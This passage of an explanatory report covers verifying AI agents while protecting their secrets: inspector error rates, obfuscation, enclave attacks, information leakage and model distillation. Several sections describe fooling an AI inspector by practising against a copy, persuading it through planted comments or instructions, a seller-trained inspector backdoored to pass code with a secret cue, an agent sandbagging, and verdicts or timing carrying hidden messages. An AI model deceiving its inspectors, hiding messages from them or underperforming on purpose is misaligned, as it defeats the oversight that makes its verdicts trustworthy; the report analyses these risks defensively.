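| Share of programs that are untrustworthy | Chance a program is trustworthy without inspection | After a "safe" verdict, if the inspector misses 10% | After a "safe" verdict, if it misses 42% |
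|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 95% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| **20%** | 80% | 97.4% | 90.0% |
| **40%** | 60% | 93.4% | 77.2% |
| **80%** | 20% | 70.4% | 36.1% |

With the weaker inspector, if 40% of programs are untrustworthy, the supplier should refuse to ship even after a "safe" verdict, because the chance that the program is trustworthy is only 77.2%, below the 80% the supplier needs. With the better inspector, the supplier would be justified in shipping after a "safe" verdict until about 70% of programs were untrustworthy.

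Halving the better inspector's misses would raise the 93.4% to 96.6%, while halving its false alarms would raise it only to 93.6%. False alarms mainly cause owners to miss good deals, but they also make "unsafe" verdicts hard to interpret. If 5% of programs are untrustworthy, the better inspector rejects about 45 bad programs and 48 good ones in every 1,000, so more than half of its rejections are wrong. An owner that gets an "unsafe" verdict about a partner it has good reason to trust may want a second inspection before rejecting the deal.

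The formula also shows why an inspector's published success rate can mislead. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, to check solutions to a puzzle in which no two connected points may share a colour. When the model accepted a solution, it was right 83% of the time, but it accepted only 14% of the correct solutions, and its accuracy was 35%. If the 35% covers all the solutions tested, about 73% of them were correct and the model accepted about 8% of the wrong ones. If only 20% of the solutions had been correct and the model had accepted correct and wrong ones at the same rates, it would have been right only 31% of the time when it accepted one. Newer models would probably do better, but a supplier should still ask what proportion of the programs in the inspector's tests were good.

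### Deceiving the inspector

These calculations treat the miss rate as fixed, but a dishonest owner can raise it. If an owner has its own copy of the inspector, it can try thousands of versions of its program until one passes, as the Go adversaries practised against a frozen KataGo. If every untrustworthy owner succeeds, the "safe" verdicts in the supplier's example are right 59% of the time, slightly less than the 60% the supplier would expect without inspection. Shumailov and colleagues raise the same concern about using open models, since attackers can prepare deceptive inputs offline. But the owners need to examine the inspector before they can trust it, and an owner that can examine it thoroughly can also practise against it.

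The owners can agree on a list of suitable inspectors, commit to their programs, and only then draw an inspector at random. A dishonest owner would then have to prepare a program that fools most of the inspectors on the list.

A program can also try to persuade an inspector that is a language model. Its comments might claim that an earlier audit cleared the code, or give the inspector instructions. Deleting comments before the inspection removes the easiest route, but a neural network that the inspector questions can still try to persuade it through its answers. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. In their puzzle test, the model wrote correct checking code more often than it judged solutions correctly itself. An inspector could likewise write a test that the program has to pass, and base the verdict on the result. An inspector may also understand the program less well than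 whoever wrote it, and the owners can't fix that by protecting the hardware.

A seller that trained the inspector may have taught it to pass any program that contains a secret cue, such as the two-space indent that changed Oak's behaviour in the sandbagging game. Attestation wouldn't reveal this, because the agreed inspector really would be running. Each side could instead choose one inspector, and the program would pass only if both judged it safe. If the inspectors' mistakes were independent, 99% of the supplier's "safe" verdicts would be right. If they made the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data, the figure would stay at 93%.

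### Messages hidden in a verdict

Letting each side choose an inspector creates a new risk, because the seller's inspector reads the buyer's secrets and helps determine the verdict. It could leak information by voting "unsafe" whenever the buyer's price limit is above 500. A neutral inspector could do the same if a program persuaded it to cooperate.

Even an honest inspector can leak a secret if the rival controls what the inspector judges. Suppose the inspector reports whether two programs would make a deal, and the seller submits a program that accepts only if the buyer's code shows a limit of at least 500. The seller then learns from an honest "yes" that the limit is at least 500. The owners can prevent this by letting the inspector read everything while allowing each program to see only what the other side has chosen to disclose.

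The number of allowed outputs limits how much one verdict can leak. A "yes" or "no" can distinguish only two cases, while a three-digit price can distinguish 1,000, enough to reveal an agent's exact price limit. Free text can leak much more, which is a reason to keep explanations out of the verdict or send them only to the owner of the program they concern.

The time a verdict takes can also carry a message. A program might run for one minute if the limit is low and ten if it is high. Releasing every verdict at a fixed time prevents this. Duddu and He take a similar precaution when their model searches a private database. The model reads every record once, even irrelevant ones, so that an observer can't tell from the access pattern which records mattered.

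### Attacks on the enclave

Someone with access to the machine may be able to read secrets without going through the inspector. Shumailov and colleagues list attacks that measure how long a calculation takes, how much power it uses or what electromagnetic signals it gives off. Duddu and He leave these attacks outside their security claims. Since 2025, security researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protection of several widely used enclaves by placing an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. In some cases they recovered keys used for attestation, which would let an attacker pass off an ordinary computer as a genuine enclave.

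A rival that hosts the enclave therefore has the best opportunity to break it. The owners should use a machine that neither of them controls, in a data centre that restricts physical access, and should check both where the machine is and what it is running.

Stephenson and colleagues propose to split the secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that k of them would have to conspire to reconstruct it. Suppose each has a probability p of getting caught, and that if any is caught they all pay a penalty C. If nobody is caught, which has a probability of (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, they share the secret's value ω equally. Conspiring doesn't pay as long as

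ω ≤ kC × [1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>] / (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If the penalty is $1 million and each provider has a 20% chance of getting caught, a single enclave can protect a secret worth up to $250,000, while a scheme that takes five providers to break can protect one worth about $10 million. These figures use the paper's final formula, though an earlier line in the paper uses different probabilities.

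The formula assumes that providers are caught independently and that an attack leaves traces. A device that only records traffic between processor and memory may leave very few. If the chance of catching each provider falls to 1%, the five-provider scheme protects only about $258,000. An outsider who breaks a chip that all five use wouldn't need to conspire with anyone. For a secret worth more than the limit, Stephenson and colleagues find that disclosing only part of it inside the enclave is still better than disclosing nothing. An agent's owner could do this by loading a small decision module without the agent's main model.

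## Handing over obfuscated code

An enclave keeps a program secret only while the enclave's hardware resists attack. Obfuscation would instead protect the program by rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but its inner workings are hard to learn. The owner could then give the rewritten program to a rival, and the rival could run it on its own machines.

Suppose a buyer gives a seller an obfuscated purchasing program. The seller enters a price, and the program either refuses or returns a signed order that the buyer's bank will honour. The seller runs the program itself, so it knows which program it is dealing with. The program contains the buyer's limit, 500, and the secret key that signs the orders. The buyer wants to hide both, but obfuscation can protect only the key.

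### Why perfect obfuscation is impossible

With ideal obfuscation, which cryptographers call *virtual black-box obfuscation*, a rival holding the file learns only what it could learn by sending inputs to the owner's server and reading the answers. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method achieves this for every program. They constructed a program containing a secret that anyone with a working copy can extract, however unreadable the code, but that no one can learn just by sending the program inputs.

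Suppose a program contains two secret 20-digit numbers, a and b, and a price limit. It accepts two kinds of input:

- If the input is a number, the program answers b if the number is a, and 0 otherwise.
- If the input is another program, it runs that program on a. If the result is b, it prints the price limit. Otherwise it prints 0.

A rival that can only send inputs will see nothing but zeros. At a billion guesses a second, it would need about 1,600 years on average to find a, and it can't write a program that turns a into b without knowing b. But a rival with a copy of the program can run it with the copy as its input. The outer copy then runs the inner copy on a, gets b, and prints the limit. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the rival doesn't need to read the code and the obfuscated copy must produce the same outputs as the original. The full proof also covers programs too large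 to fit into their own input.

The example is artificial, but programs that read each other's code also take programs as input. An agent that shared its private terms with any program that behaved like itself would have the same weakness.

The theorem doesn't rule out hiding particular programs. For example, a program might check whether an entered password x equals the correct password a. Its owner can take a one-way permutation f, store only y = f(a), and have the program check whether f(x) = y. The new program accepts the same password, but a reader can't work back from y to a.

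### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. Under the formal definition in Nevin (2026), a paper on obfuscating quantum circuits, the obfuscated program must give the same answer as the original on every input and be larger only by a limited factor. If two programs have the same size and give the same answers, nobody with feasible computing power can tell which of them an obfuscated file came from.

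For example, one purchasing program might accept any price up to 500, while another accepts any price up to 800 − 300, where 800 is the buyer's budget and 300 is its expected transport cost. If the owner pads both programs to the same size and obfuscates them, a seller given one can't tell which it has, so it can't learn the budget or the transport cost. It can still learn the limit of 500, because a program with a different limit would give different answers.

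A slow version of this is easy to build. The obfuscator goes through all programs of the same size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that matches the original's output on every input. Two equivalent programs of equal size then produce the same file. The search takes far too long for all but tiny programs, so researchers study methods that run in reasonable time. These methods are secure only if the rival's computing power is limited. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that such a method, if secure against unlimited computing power, would overturn a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

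Goldwasser and Rothblum also proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is the best possible obfuscator. Suppose another method, B, hides a program's secrets better. B's output is itself a program that gives the same answers as the original. If the owner pads the original to the size of B's output and runs both through the indistinguishability obfuscator, nobody can tell the two resulting files apart. The file made from B's output can't reveal more than B's output does, since anyone holding that output could obfuscate it themselves. The file made from the original therefore can't reveal more than B's output either.

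So a secret is safe if some equivalent program of similar size hides it. The password is safe because a version of the check that stores only f(a) hides it. Obfuscating the plain version, with enough padding, gives the same protection.

The buyer's signing key needs to be *puncturable*, which means its owner can make a damaged version that signs every order except one. Suppose the seller wants to forge an order at 501. The program never signs at 501, so the buyer could replace the full key with one that can't sign that order, and the program's answers wouldn't change. By definition, the two obfuscated files look alike. The file with the damaged key doesn't help anyone sign at 501, so the file with the full key can't help either. Otherwise, the seller could tell the files apart by trying to forge the order.

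### What researchers have run

Garg and colleagues published the first candidate construction in 2013, and *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (Apon, Huang and colleagues) describes the first implementation of that approach. *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding* (Halevi, Halevi and colleagues, 2017) implements a related design but leaves out one protection to keep it feasible. The obfuscator works on programs that read the input bit by bit, and some programs need to read the same bit twice. An attacker can then enter 0 the first time and 1 the second, and learn something from an answer that no real input would produce. Without protection against this, the implementation could handle only programs that read each bit once.

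In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to base indistinguishability obfuscation on assumptions that cryptographers already trusted. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called this "a pretty amazing theoretical result" in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Schneier on Security, 2020), but warned that it was nowhere near practical use. A quantum computer could also break their construction, and Nevin writes that finding an efficient one known to be secure against quantum computers remains an open problem.

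*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a design from a family meant to resist quantum computers, although it relies on newer, less tested assumptions. Earlier methods repeated a computationally heavy encryption step for every bit of input. In Diamond iO, the file instead contains two large matrices for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and the user multiplies together the ones that match the input. A 64-bit input needs 128 matrices, which cover about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs.

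The latest version of the paper estimates that this makes the step at least 2<sup>118</sup> times as fast as before, so that it takes less than 10<sup>−31</sup>% of the total running time. At that percentage, if the improved step took a billionth of a second, a single run of the obfuscated program would take more than 10<sup>24</sup> seconds, or about 30 quadrillion years. Suegami and colleagues themselves write that indistinguishability obfuscation "remains far from practical".

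The team has run a reduced version. According to Suegami's (2025) workshop slides, also titled *Diamond iO*, the code handled only linear operations, hid a key instead of the whole program, and omitted the last step needed for full indistinguishability obfuscation. The security settings may also have been too optimistic. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit program can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file.

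A program that takes a 4-bit input has only 16 possible inputs, so its owner could hand over a table of the 16 answers. The table would reveal nothing that the rival couldn't learn by running the program 16 times. The buyer in the example could likewise replace its program with 500 signed orders, one for each whole-number price it accepts. Obfuscation is useful only for programs with too many inputs to list.

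The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, sets a target of 64-bit inputs for the third quarter of 2026 and calls this the first practical obfuscation "beyond lookup-table scale". PSE is a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. The roadmap was 10% complete in May 2026, and PSE's list of posts on the subject included no 64-bit result by August.

In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) designed a signature scheme whose security depends on obfuscated programs containing a puncturable key. They published the programs unobfuscated because even the best current obfuscation methods would have made them too large.

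An agent that reads text needs far more than 64 bits of input. A 20-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, as in the earlier example, takes about 266 bits. Jain, Jin and colleagues explain in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* that the size of an obfuscated program can depend on the length of its input and not on its running time. The size need not depend on input length either if a formal proof of a certain kind shows that the two programs are equivalent. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) achieve this kind of obfuscation under weaker assumptions in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*. These theoretical results suggest that obfuscating a large agent may not be hopeless, but nobody has come close to doing it.

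### What a rival learns by running the program

Even a perfect obfuscator would leave the rival with grey-box access, because the rival could run the program on any input. The Go adversary needed only that access to beat KataGo. In the purchasing example, the seller can find the limit by trying 500, then 750 or 250 depending on the result, and so on. Ten tries are enough to find any whole number from 0 to 1,000. The seller then keeps the signed order at 500.

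The table shows what the seller could get from the buyer's program if the obfuscation were secure.

| What the seller wants | Can it get this by running the program? |
|---|---|
| **The answer to a particular offer** | Yes |
| **The price limit** | Yes, in about ten tries |
| **A message that makes the program overpay** | Often, if one exists and the seller searches long enough |
| **The budget and costs behind the limit** | No, unless they affect the answers |
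| **The signing key** | No, if the buyer used a suitable design |
| **The weights, to fine-tune a copy** | No, though it could train an imitation on the answers |

The last row describes a benefit, because a rival with an obfuscated copy can't remove the agent's trained refusals by fine-tuning or read its activations. But the rival can practise attacking the copy in private for as long as it likes, whereas an owner that keeps the agent on its own server can limit and watch the rival's attempts. A hosted agent can therefore be safer than an obfuscated copy, even if the obfuscation is perfect.

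The owner can't solve this by writing a limit into the program. If the program allows only one offer, the seller can save a copy first and make another offer from that copy. Making the program's choices random doesn't solve it either. If the program accepts a price of 520 one time in ten and takes its random numbers from the seller's machine, the seller can restart it until it accepts. The program could instead calculate its choice from the price and a hidden key, so that restarting doesn't change the answer, but the seller would then try 520.01, 520.02 and so on until one worked.

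Without outside help, software can't limit how many questions a rival asks it. Muraleedharan and colleagues' scheme stores its signing key in a quantum state that signing destroys, but this requires a quantum computer. They note that without one, a single-use key needs something like a public ledger. An obfuscated agent could similarly answer only if the rival gives it cryptographic proof that the question has been recorded on a ledger, where the owner could see and count the questions. PSE plans to start work in late 2026 on checking short proofs inside an obfuscated program. Until that works, an owner who wants to limit a rival's questions has to host the agent or put it in an enclave.

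### Which ways of checking an agent still work

Obfuscation also affects a rival that honestly wants to know whether the agent will cooperate.

Simulation still works on obfuscated code, because it only requires running the program. Alice could simulate the company's assistant in the trust game, and Oesterheld's program could copy an opponent's simulated move. But long chains of simulations become very slow if the whole program is obfuscated, since each program runs the next one inside itself. If obfuscation made programs twice as slow, the slowdown would double with each level, and a chain of 100 would take about 10<sup>30</sup> times as long. Owners should therefore leave the part that simulates in readable code and obfuscate only the module that contains the secret.

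Obfuscation also makes it harder for someone simulating the agent to rule out tricks. Anyone reading Turncoat's unobfuscated code could see that it cooperates on small orders and defects on large ones. An obfuscated version could cooperate unless the input contained a secret 20-digit number. The technique that hides the buyer's password would also hide this number, and no feasible amount of testing would find it.

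A rival can't analyse an obfuscated program by reading it or searching for proofs about it, unless the program is tiny. The result is the same as with the overly complicated code described earlier. DUPOC would defect against the program even if its owner were honest, and CUPOD would cooperate with it even if the program always defected.

The owner can attach a zero-knowledge proof to give the rival some of the information it would get from reading the code. The proof must show that the original program has the promised property, such as signing every order at a price of 400 or less, and that the obfuscated file came from that program. Since obfuscation preserves every answer, a property of the original's answers also holds for the file. DUPOC could cooperate if it accepted such proofs and the property were "this program cooperates with DUPOC".

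The second part of the proof would be slow today. At the 10,000-fold slowdown mentioned earlier, proving the six-hour obfuscation of a 4-bit program would take nearly seven years. A neutral inspector could instead read the original, obfuscate it, and release the obfuscated file with a verdict on the original. The rival would then have to trust the inspector, and obfuscation was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

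### Scrambled weights

Companies that install models on customers' phones and other devices already use faster methods of hiding them. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes schemes that store scrambled weights on the device and keep the information needed to unscramble them in a small enclave. The device's graphics processor does most of the computation with the scrambled weights, and the enclave corrects the results.

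Some of these schemes scramble only a few weights. NNSplitter, for example, changes the 0.002% that matter most. Attackers can spot the changed weights by sorting all the weights by size, because trained weights form a smooth curve while the replacements form clusters. They can then retrain only the weights in the clusters and get a nearly perfect copy of the model.

Other schemes scramble every weight, but this doesn't always help if the owner started from a public model, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. Suppose three weights in the public model are 2, 4 and 6, the owner's private versions are 2.1, 3.9 and 6.2, and the scheme multiplies them all by a secret number, 5, to give 10.5, 19.5 and 31. An attacker that divides these by the public weights gets 5.25, 4.88 and 5.17. The average is about 5.1, and dividing the scrambled weights by it gives 2.06, 3.83 and 6.08,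 close to the private weights. Zheng and colleagues report that attackers used this similarity to defeat a scheme called Soter. They propose a replacement, but because earlier schemes have been broken, it makes sense to wait until other teams have attacked it before relying on it.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that even when such a scheme works, an attacker can still query the model and train a copy on its answers. At best, then, the scheme limits an attacker to the same grey-box access that cryptographic obfuscation would leave.

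A second group of methods disguises the calculations instead of the weights. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, replace simple arithmetic with longer formulas that mix it with operations on individual bits. For example, x − y always equals

(x XOR y) − 2 × (NOT x AND y).

With x = 13 and y = 6, the first bracket is 11 and the second is 2, so the result is 11 − 4 = 7. A program with millions of such formulas is hard to read. In tests on seven models, a reverse-engineering tool correctly identified only 4.5% of the operations, compared with about 37% under an earlier obfuscation method. But Hu and colleagues claim only that the method makes reverse engineering take more work, since other tools can in principle simplify the formulas. They also note that two earlier methods left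 data exposed while the model ran, so an attacker could learn about the model by watching that data.

These methods mostly address a different danger from the one a negotiating agent faces. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on models that run on users' devices. Half of the defences aimed to prevent theft of the model. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, which use inputs chosen to make a model fail, but none of the defence papers addressed them. A company that sells a model loses most from theft, while an agent that reveals its code or weights in a negotiation may lose more if a rival finds an input that makes it fail.

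The practical methods also offer weaker assurance. The designer of a scrambling scheme can report only that it survived the attacks people tried. Cryptographic obfuscation comes with a proof that anyone who breaks it must also break a stated mathematical assumption, which other researchers can test separately. This guarantee is strong when the assumption has survived decades of attempts to break it. It is weaker for Diamond iO, which depends on one assumption that its designers introduced and another that researchers have already broken in some forms. Suegami describes ways to avoid those attacks.

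An owner can repair a hosted agent if someone finds a flaw in its protection, but can't recall an obfuscated file once the rival has it. The rival can keep the file until a new attack appears, so obfuscation suits secrets that lose their value quickly, such as the price limit for a deal that closes this week. A signing key shouldn't be in the file if the owner can keep it on its own server and sign each order there.

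## Counting what repeated answers give away

Proofs, joint computations, neutral inspectors and obfuscated programs can all hide how an agent works, but they still give a rival answers about it. Enough answers can reveal the secret the owner wanted to protect.

Suppose an agent's threshold for giving in to threats is one of 1,024 possible levels, and its owner wants to keep it secret. The owner never shows the code but lets the rival put yes-or-no questions to a neutral inspector. The rival can search by halves, as the seller did to find the buyer's price limit, first asking whether the agent would resist a threat at level 512. Either answer leaves 512 possible levels, and each further answer halves that number. After ten answers only one level is left, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

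### Leakage in bits

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, measures a secret's *vulnerability*, which is the chance that a rival would name it correctly in one guess. If all 1,024 levels are equally likely, the threshold's vulnerability is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. Leakage is the number of times that this chance doubles:

leakage in bits = log<sub>2</sub>(vulnerability after the answers ÷ vulnerability before).

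The ten answers raise the chance from 1/1,024 to 1, so they leak 10 bits.

A set of n yes-or-no answers can raise the rival's chance of guessing the secret by at most a factor of 2<sup>n</sup>. There are at most 2<sup>n</sup> different sequences of answers, and the rival has one best guess for each. The chance that a given sequence comes up and its guess is right is at most the probability of the secret's most likely value, which is the original vulnerability. The total over all the sequences is therefore at most 2<sup>n</sup> times the original vulnerability. The limit also holds if the rival chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, or if the answers are partly random.

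An owner can use this bound to track how much the answers may have revealed about each secret, even if they come through different channels, by multiplying the numbers of possible outputs of each release.

| Release | Possible outputs | Rival's chance of naming the threshold is at most |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | None | 0.1% |
| **Inspector's verdict** | 2 (yes, no) | 0.2% |
| **Zero-knowledge proof that the rival asked for** | 2 (proof, no proof) | 0.4% |
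| **Question the agent may decline** | 3 (yes, no, declined) | 1.2% |
| **Joint computation that returns one of eight price bands** | 8 | 9.4% |

These are upper limits, because an answer that would be the same whatever the threshold was leaks nothing about it. The count also has to start from what the rival already believes. If the rival thinks one level is 30% likely, two answers could be enough to make the rival certain.

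### Fixed and adaptive questions

The questions the rival may ask determine how close it gets to the limit of 2<sup>n</sup>. The table shows its chance of guessing the threshold in one try.

| Questions | After 1 answer | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Is it above x?", with each x chosen after the last answer** | 0.2% | 3.1% | 100% |
| **"Is it above x?", with every x fixed in advance** | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
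| **"Is it exactly x?"** | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Ten levels fixed in advance can divide the range into only 11 parts, and most of the questions are wasted. For example, once the rival knows that the threshold is above 512, it learns nothing by asking whether the threshold is above 200. Smith similarly compares a password checker, where k guesses can separate only k + 1 cases, with a binary search, which can separate 2<sup>k</sup>.

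Boreale and Pampaloni give a more extreme example in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*. One of 1,000 envelopes contains a secret, and each of the others contains a note identifying that envelope. Someone who can read each note before choosing the next envelope finds the secret by opening at most two, while someone who has to list the envelopes in advance may need 999.

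This advantage has a proven limit. If the answers contain no randomness, a fixed list can reveal as much as any adaptive strategy if it includes every question the strategy might ask. The search by halves asks only ten questions, but it draws them from 1,023 possibilities, so a fixed list would need all 1,023. If an inspector allows only five different questions, the rival gains little by adapting.

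Fixing the questions in advance doesn't help if the rival can write any question it likes. It could number the levels from 0 to 1,023 and ask for each of the ten binary digits of the threshold's number. These questions are fixed in advance and still reveal the threshold exactly. The owner therefore has to restrict the kind of question as well as the timing.

### Why some bits matter more than others

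Before Smith's paper, researchers usually measured leakage with Shannon entropy, which averages over all the possible outcomes. Smith showed that this can be misleading. Suppose an agent holds a secret 64-digit binary key, and compare two programs:

- Program A reveals the whole key if its last three digits are all 0, and otherwise prints a fixed message.
- Program B always reveals the last nine digits.

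On average, program A leaks about 8.2 bits and program B leaks 9, so B looks worse. But *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) notes that A reveals the whole key one time in eight, while a rival that has seen B's output has only one chance in 2<sup>55</sup> of guessing the rest of the key. By Smith's measure, A leaks about 61 bits and B still leaks 9.

Even this measure can give the same score to programs that aren't equally dangerous. A program that always reveals all but the last three digits leaks 61 bits, as program A does. But if a wrong guess would set off an alarm, program A is more dangerous, because the rival knows when it has the whole key and can wait until then to guess.

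The measure also counts only exact guesses, though a close guess is often enough for a rival. In the table above, ten fixed levels and ten exact guesses both leave the rival with a 1.1% chance of naming the threshold. But the fixed levels narrow it to a range of about 93 values, and a threat at the top of that range is sure to work. The exact guesses usually leave 1,014 possible values. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, address this by specifying how much the rival gains from each guess, including guesses that are close or get only part of the secret right.

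The limit of 2<sup>n</sup> still applies to these gains if they are measured from the rival's worst result. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites the "miracle" theorem, which implies that n yes-or-no answers can't multiply the rival's expected gain by more than 2<sup>n</sup>, whatever the rival wants from the secret, as long as the gain is never negative. But a rival's profit can be negative, as in the earlier example, where half of all agents paid 100 when threatened with a harm of 1,000 and each threat cost 60. The rival there threatened nobody and earned nothing. One truthful answer from each agent about whether it has the low threshold lets the rival threaten only those that will pay, and so earn an average of 20 per agent. Measured from its worst result, a loss of 60, its average has risen from 60 to 80, which is less than double, although its profit has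 risen from zero to 20.

An owner should therefore consider what each answer would let a rival do, as well as how many bits it contains. If 1,000 were the only threat this rival could make, the other nine bits of the threshold would be useless to it.

### Copying a model through its answers

Answers can also reveal the model that produces them, especially if they contain numbers. Suppose a purchasing agent reports the probability that it will accept an offer, which it calculates from a score:

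score = 3 − 0.01 × price − 0.5 × days until delivery,

probability = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−score</sup>).

A seller that knows the form of the model but not the three numbers can convert any probability p back into a score with the formula ln(p / (1 − p)). It asks about three offers. At a price of 0 with immediate delivery, the agent reports 95.3%, so the score is 3. At a price of 100 with immediate delivery, it reports 88.1%, so the score is 2 and each unit of price lowers it by 0.01. At a price of 0 with delivery in two days, it reports 88.1%, so each day lowers the score by 0.5. The seller now has the whole model and can calculate that, with immediate delivery, the agent's chance of accepting falls to one half at a price of 300.

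According to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that simple queries could recover models of this kind, as well as decision trees and neural networks, with high fidelity.

A large language model has far too many weights to recover like this, but a rival can still recover part of one. To choose the next token, the model uses a list of perhaps 4,000 internal numbers to calculate a score for each of the perhaps 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same 4,000 basic lists. Once a rival has collected enough lists of scores, each new one is a mixture of those it already has, so it can count the basic lists. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that this reveals the size of the model's internal list and when the owner has updated the model. *Let Them Steal* (2026) recounts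 that in 2024 Carlini and colleagues, with moderate access to a production language model's interface, extracted the layer that turns the internal numbers into scores, but not the many layers before it.

Liu and Moitra proved in 2025 that a rival can efficiently learn any "low-rank" language model, one whose predictions are all mixtures of a limited number of patterns, if it can choose how a text begins and see how the model continues it. *From Models to Services* also describes LLMmap, a tool that identifies which of 42 model versions an application uses. It is right more than 95% of the time after only eight interactions, even without access to the application's private instructions. The version amounts to only 5.4 bits of information, but if that version is public, the rival then knows which model to practise against.

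Competitors also copy abilities by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of similar campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who drew out reasoning that the company's models were meant to keep private. The operators did this by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

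These accounts come from the accusers. Distillation produces an imitation, not the original weights, but the imitation may still be good enough for a rival to practise against. The Go adversary trained against KataGo won a few games against other programs, and an imitation trained on an agent's answers would probably resemble that agent more closely than those programs resembled KataGo.

Owners can make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query in a distillation campaign may look harmless, so a detector has to look for patterns across many requests. That suits campaigns with millions of queries, but it would do little against a negotiating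 rival who needs only ten answers to find a threshold.

### Limiting the number of answers

An owner that wants to keep a rival's chance of naming the threshold below 1% can allow at most three yes-or-no answers, because the chance is 8/1,024 (0.8%) after three and 16/1,024 (1.6%) after four. The same limit applies to an honest verifier, which learns little from three random tests. By the earlier formula, an agent that passes all three could still fail up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence, compared with 26% after passing ten and 3% after passing 100.

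The owner can limit this leakage by running many tests and releasing a single verdict. If the inspector reports only whether the agent passed all 100 tests, the leakage is at most 1 bit, and a "yes" gives the verifier as much assurance as 100 separate passes would. Coarser verdicts also help with fewer tests. Suppose there are six yes-or-no results and all 64 combinations are equally likely. Reporting each result separately reveals all six. If the inspector reports only the number of yeses, the rival has a 7/64, or 11%, chance of guessing the individual results. If it reports only whether all six were yes, the chance is 2/64, or 3%.

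If the answer is just "no", the verifier can't tell whether the agent failed one unimportant test or all 100, so an honest owner could lose a deal over a trivial fault. If the inspector sends the details only to the agent's owner, the owner can repair the fault, but the verdict from each new inspection adds to the count of information revealed.

### Fixing the list of questions

The owner and the rival can also agree on a list of questions in advance and allow only those. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that the most a rival can learn depends only on which secrets it can tell apart using the permitted questions. Suppose the only permitted question is whether the agent accepts every price up to 400. Price limits of 500 and 900 both produce a "yes", so the rival can't distinguish them even if it asks a thousand times. This kind of question is the safest for an owner because a rival learns nothing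 more by repeating it or comparing answers with another rival.

With a fixed list, the verifier can't follow up on a suspicious answer, and an owner that knows the questions can prepare an agent for them, as Turncoat's owner did. Requiring the owner to commit to its program before it sees the list, as in the proofs of test scores, keeps it from preparing the agent this way. The owner still needs to check afterwards that the list contains no questions like those about binary digits.

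### Refusing to answer

Answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. If an agent reveals that its budgets for steel, copper and tin total 90, and then that steel and copper total 60, the rival can work out that the tin budget is 30. An obvious defence is a program, called an auditor, that checks each new question against the earlier answers and refuses it if the answer would reveal a secret.

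An auditor can miss such combinations if it ignores what the rival knows about the secrets. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with four numbers, w, x, y and z:

x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1.

If the numbers can be anything, these three answers have many solutions, so the auditor would allow them. But suppose each number is 1 if the agent already has a contract with a certain supplier and 0 if it doesn't. The last two answers show that x and y are equal. They can't both be 1, because x + y + w would then be at least 2, so x and y are 0, w and z are 1, and the rival knows all four facts.

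Even a correct auditor can leak a secret by refusing. Shmatikov retells an example by Kobbi Nissim, in which an auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of three private numbers. The rival asks for their sum and learns that it is 15. It then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. The largest must be at least 5, because the three add up to 15. If it were above 5, the rival couldn't tell which of the three it was, so the auditor would have answered. The rival can therefore conclude from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

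The same thing can happen with the threshold. Suppose it is 600, and the agent declines any question about a level within 50 of it. The rival gets ordinary answers about 512 and 768, then a refusal about 640. It now knows the threshold is between 590 and 690. With a few more questions it can find that the refusals start at 550 and end at 650, and that the threshold is halfway between. The refusals also add a third possible output, which raises the limit for ten answers from 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 to 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049.

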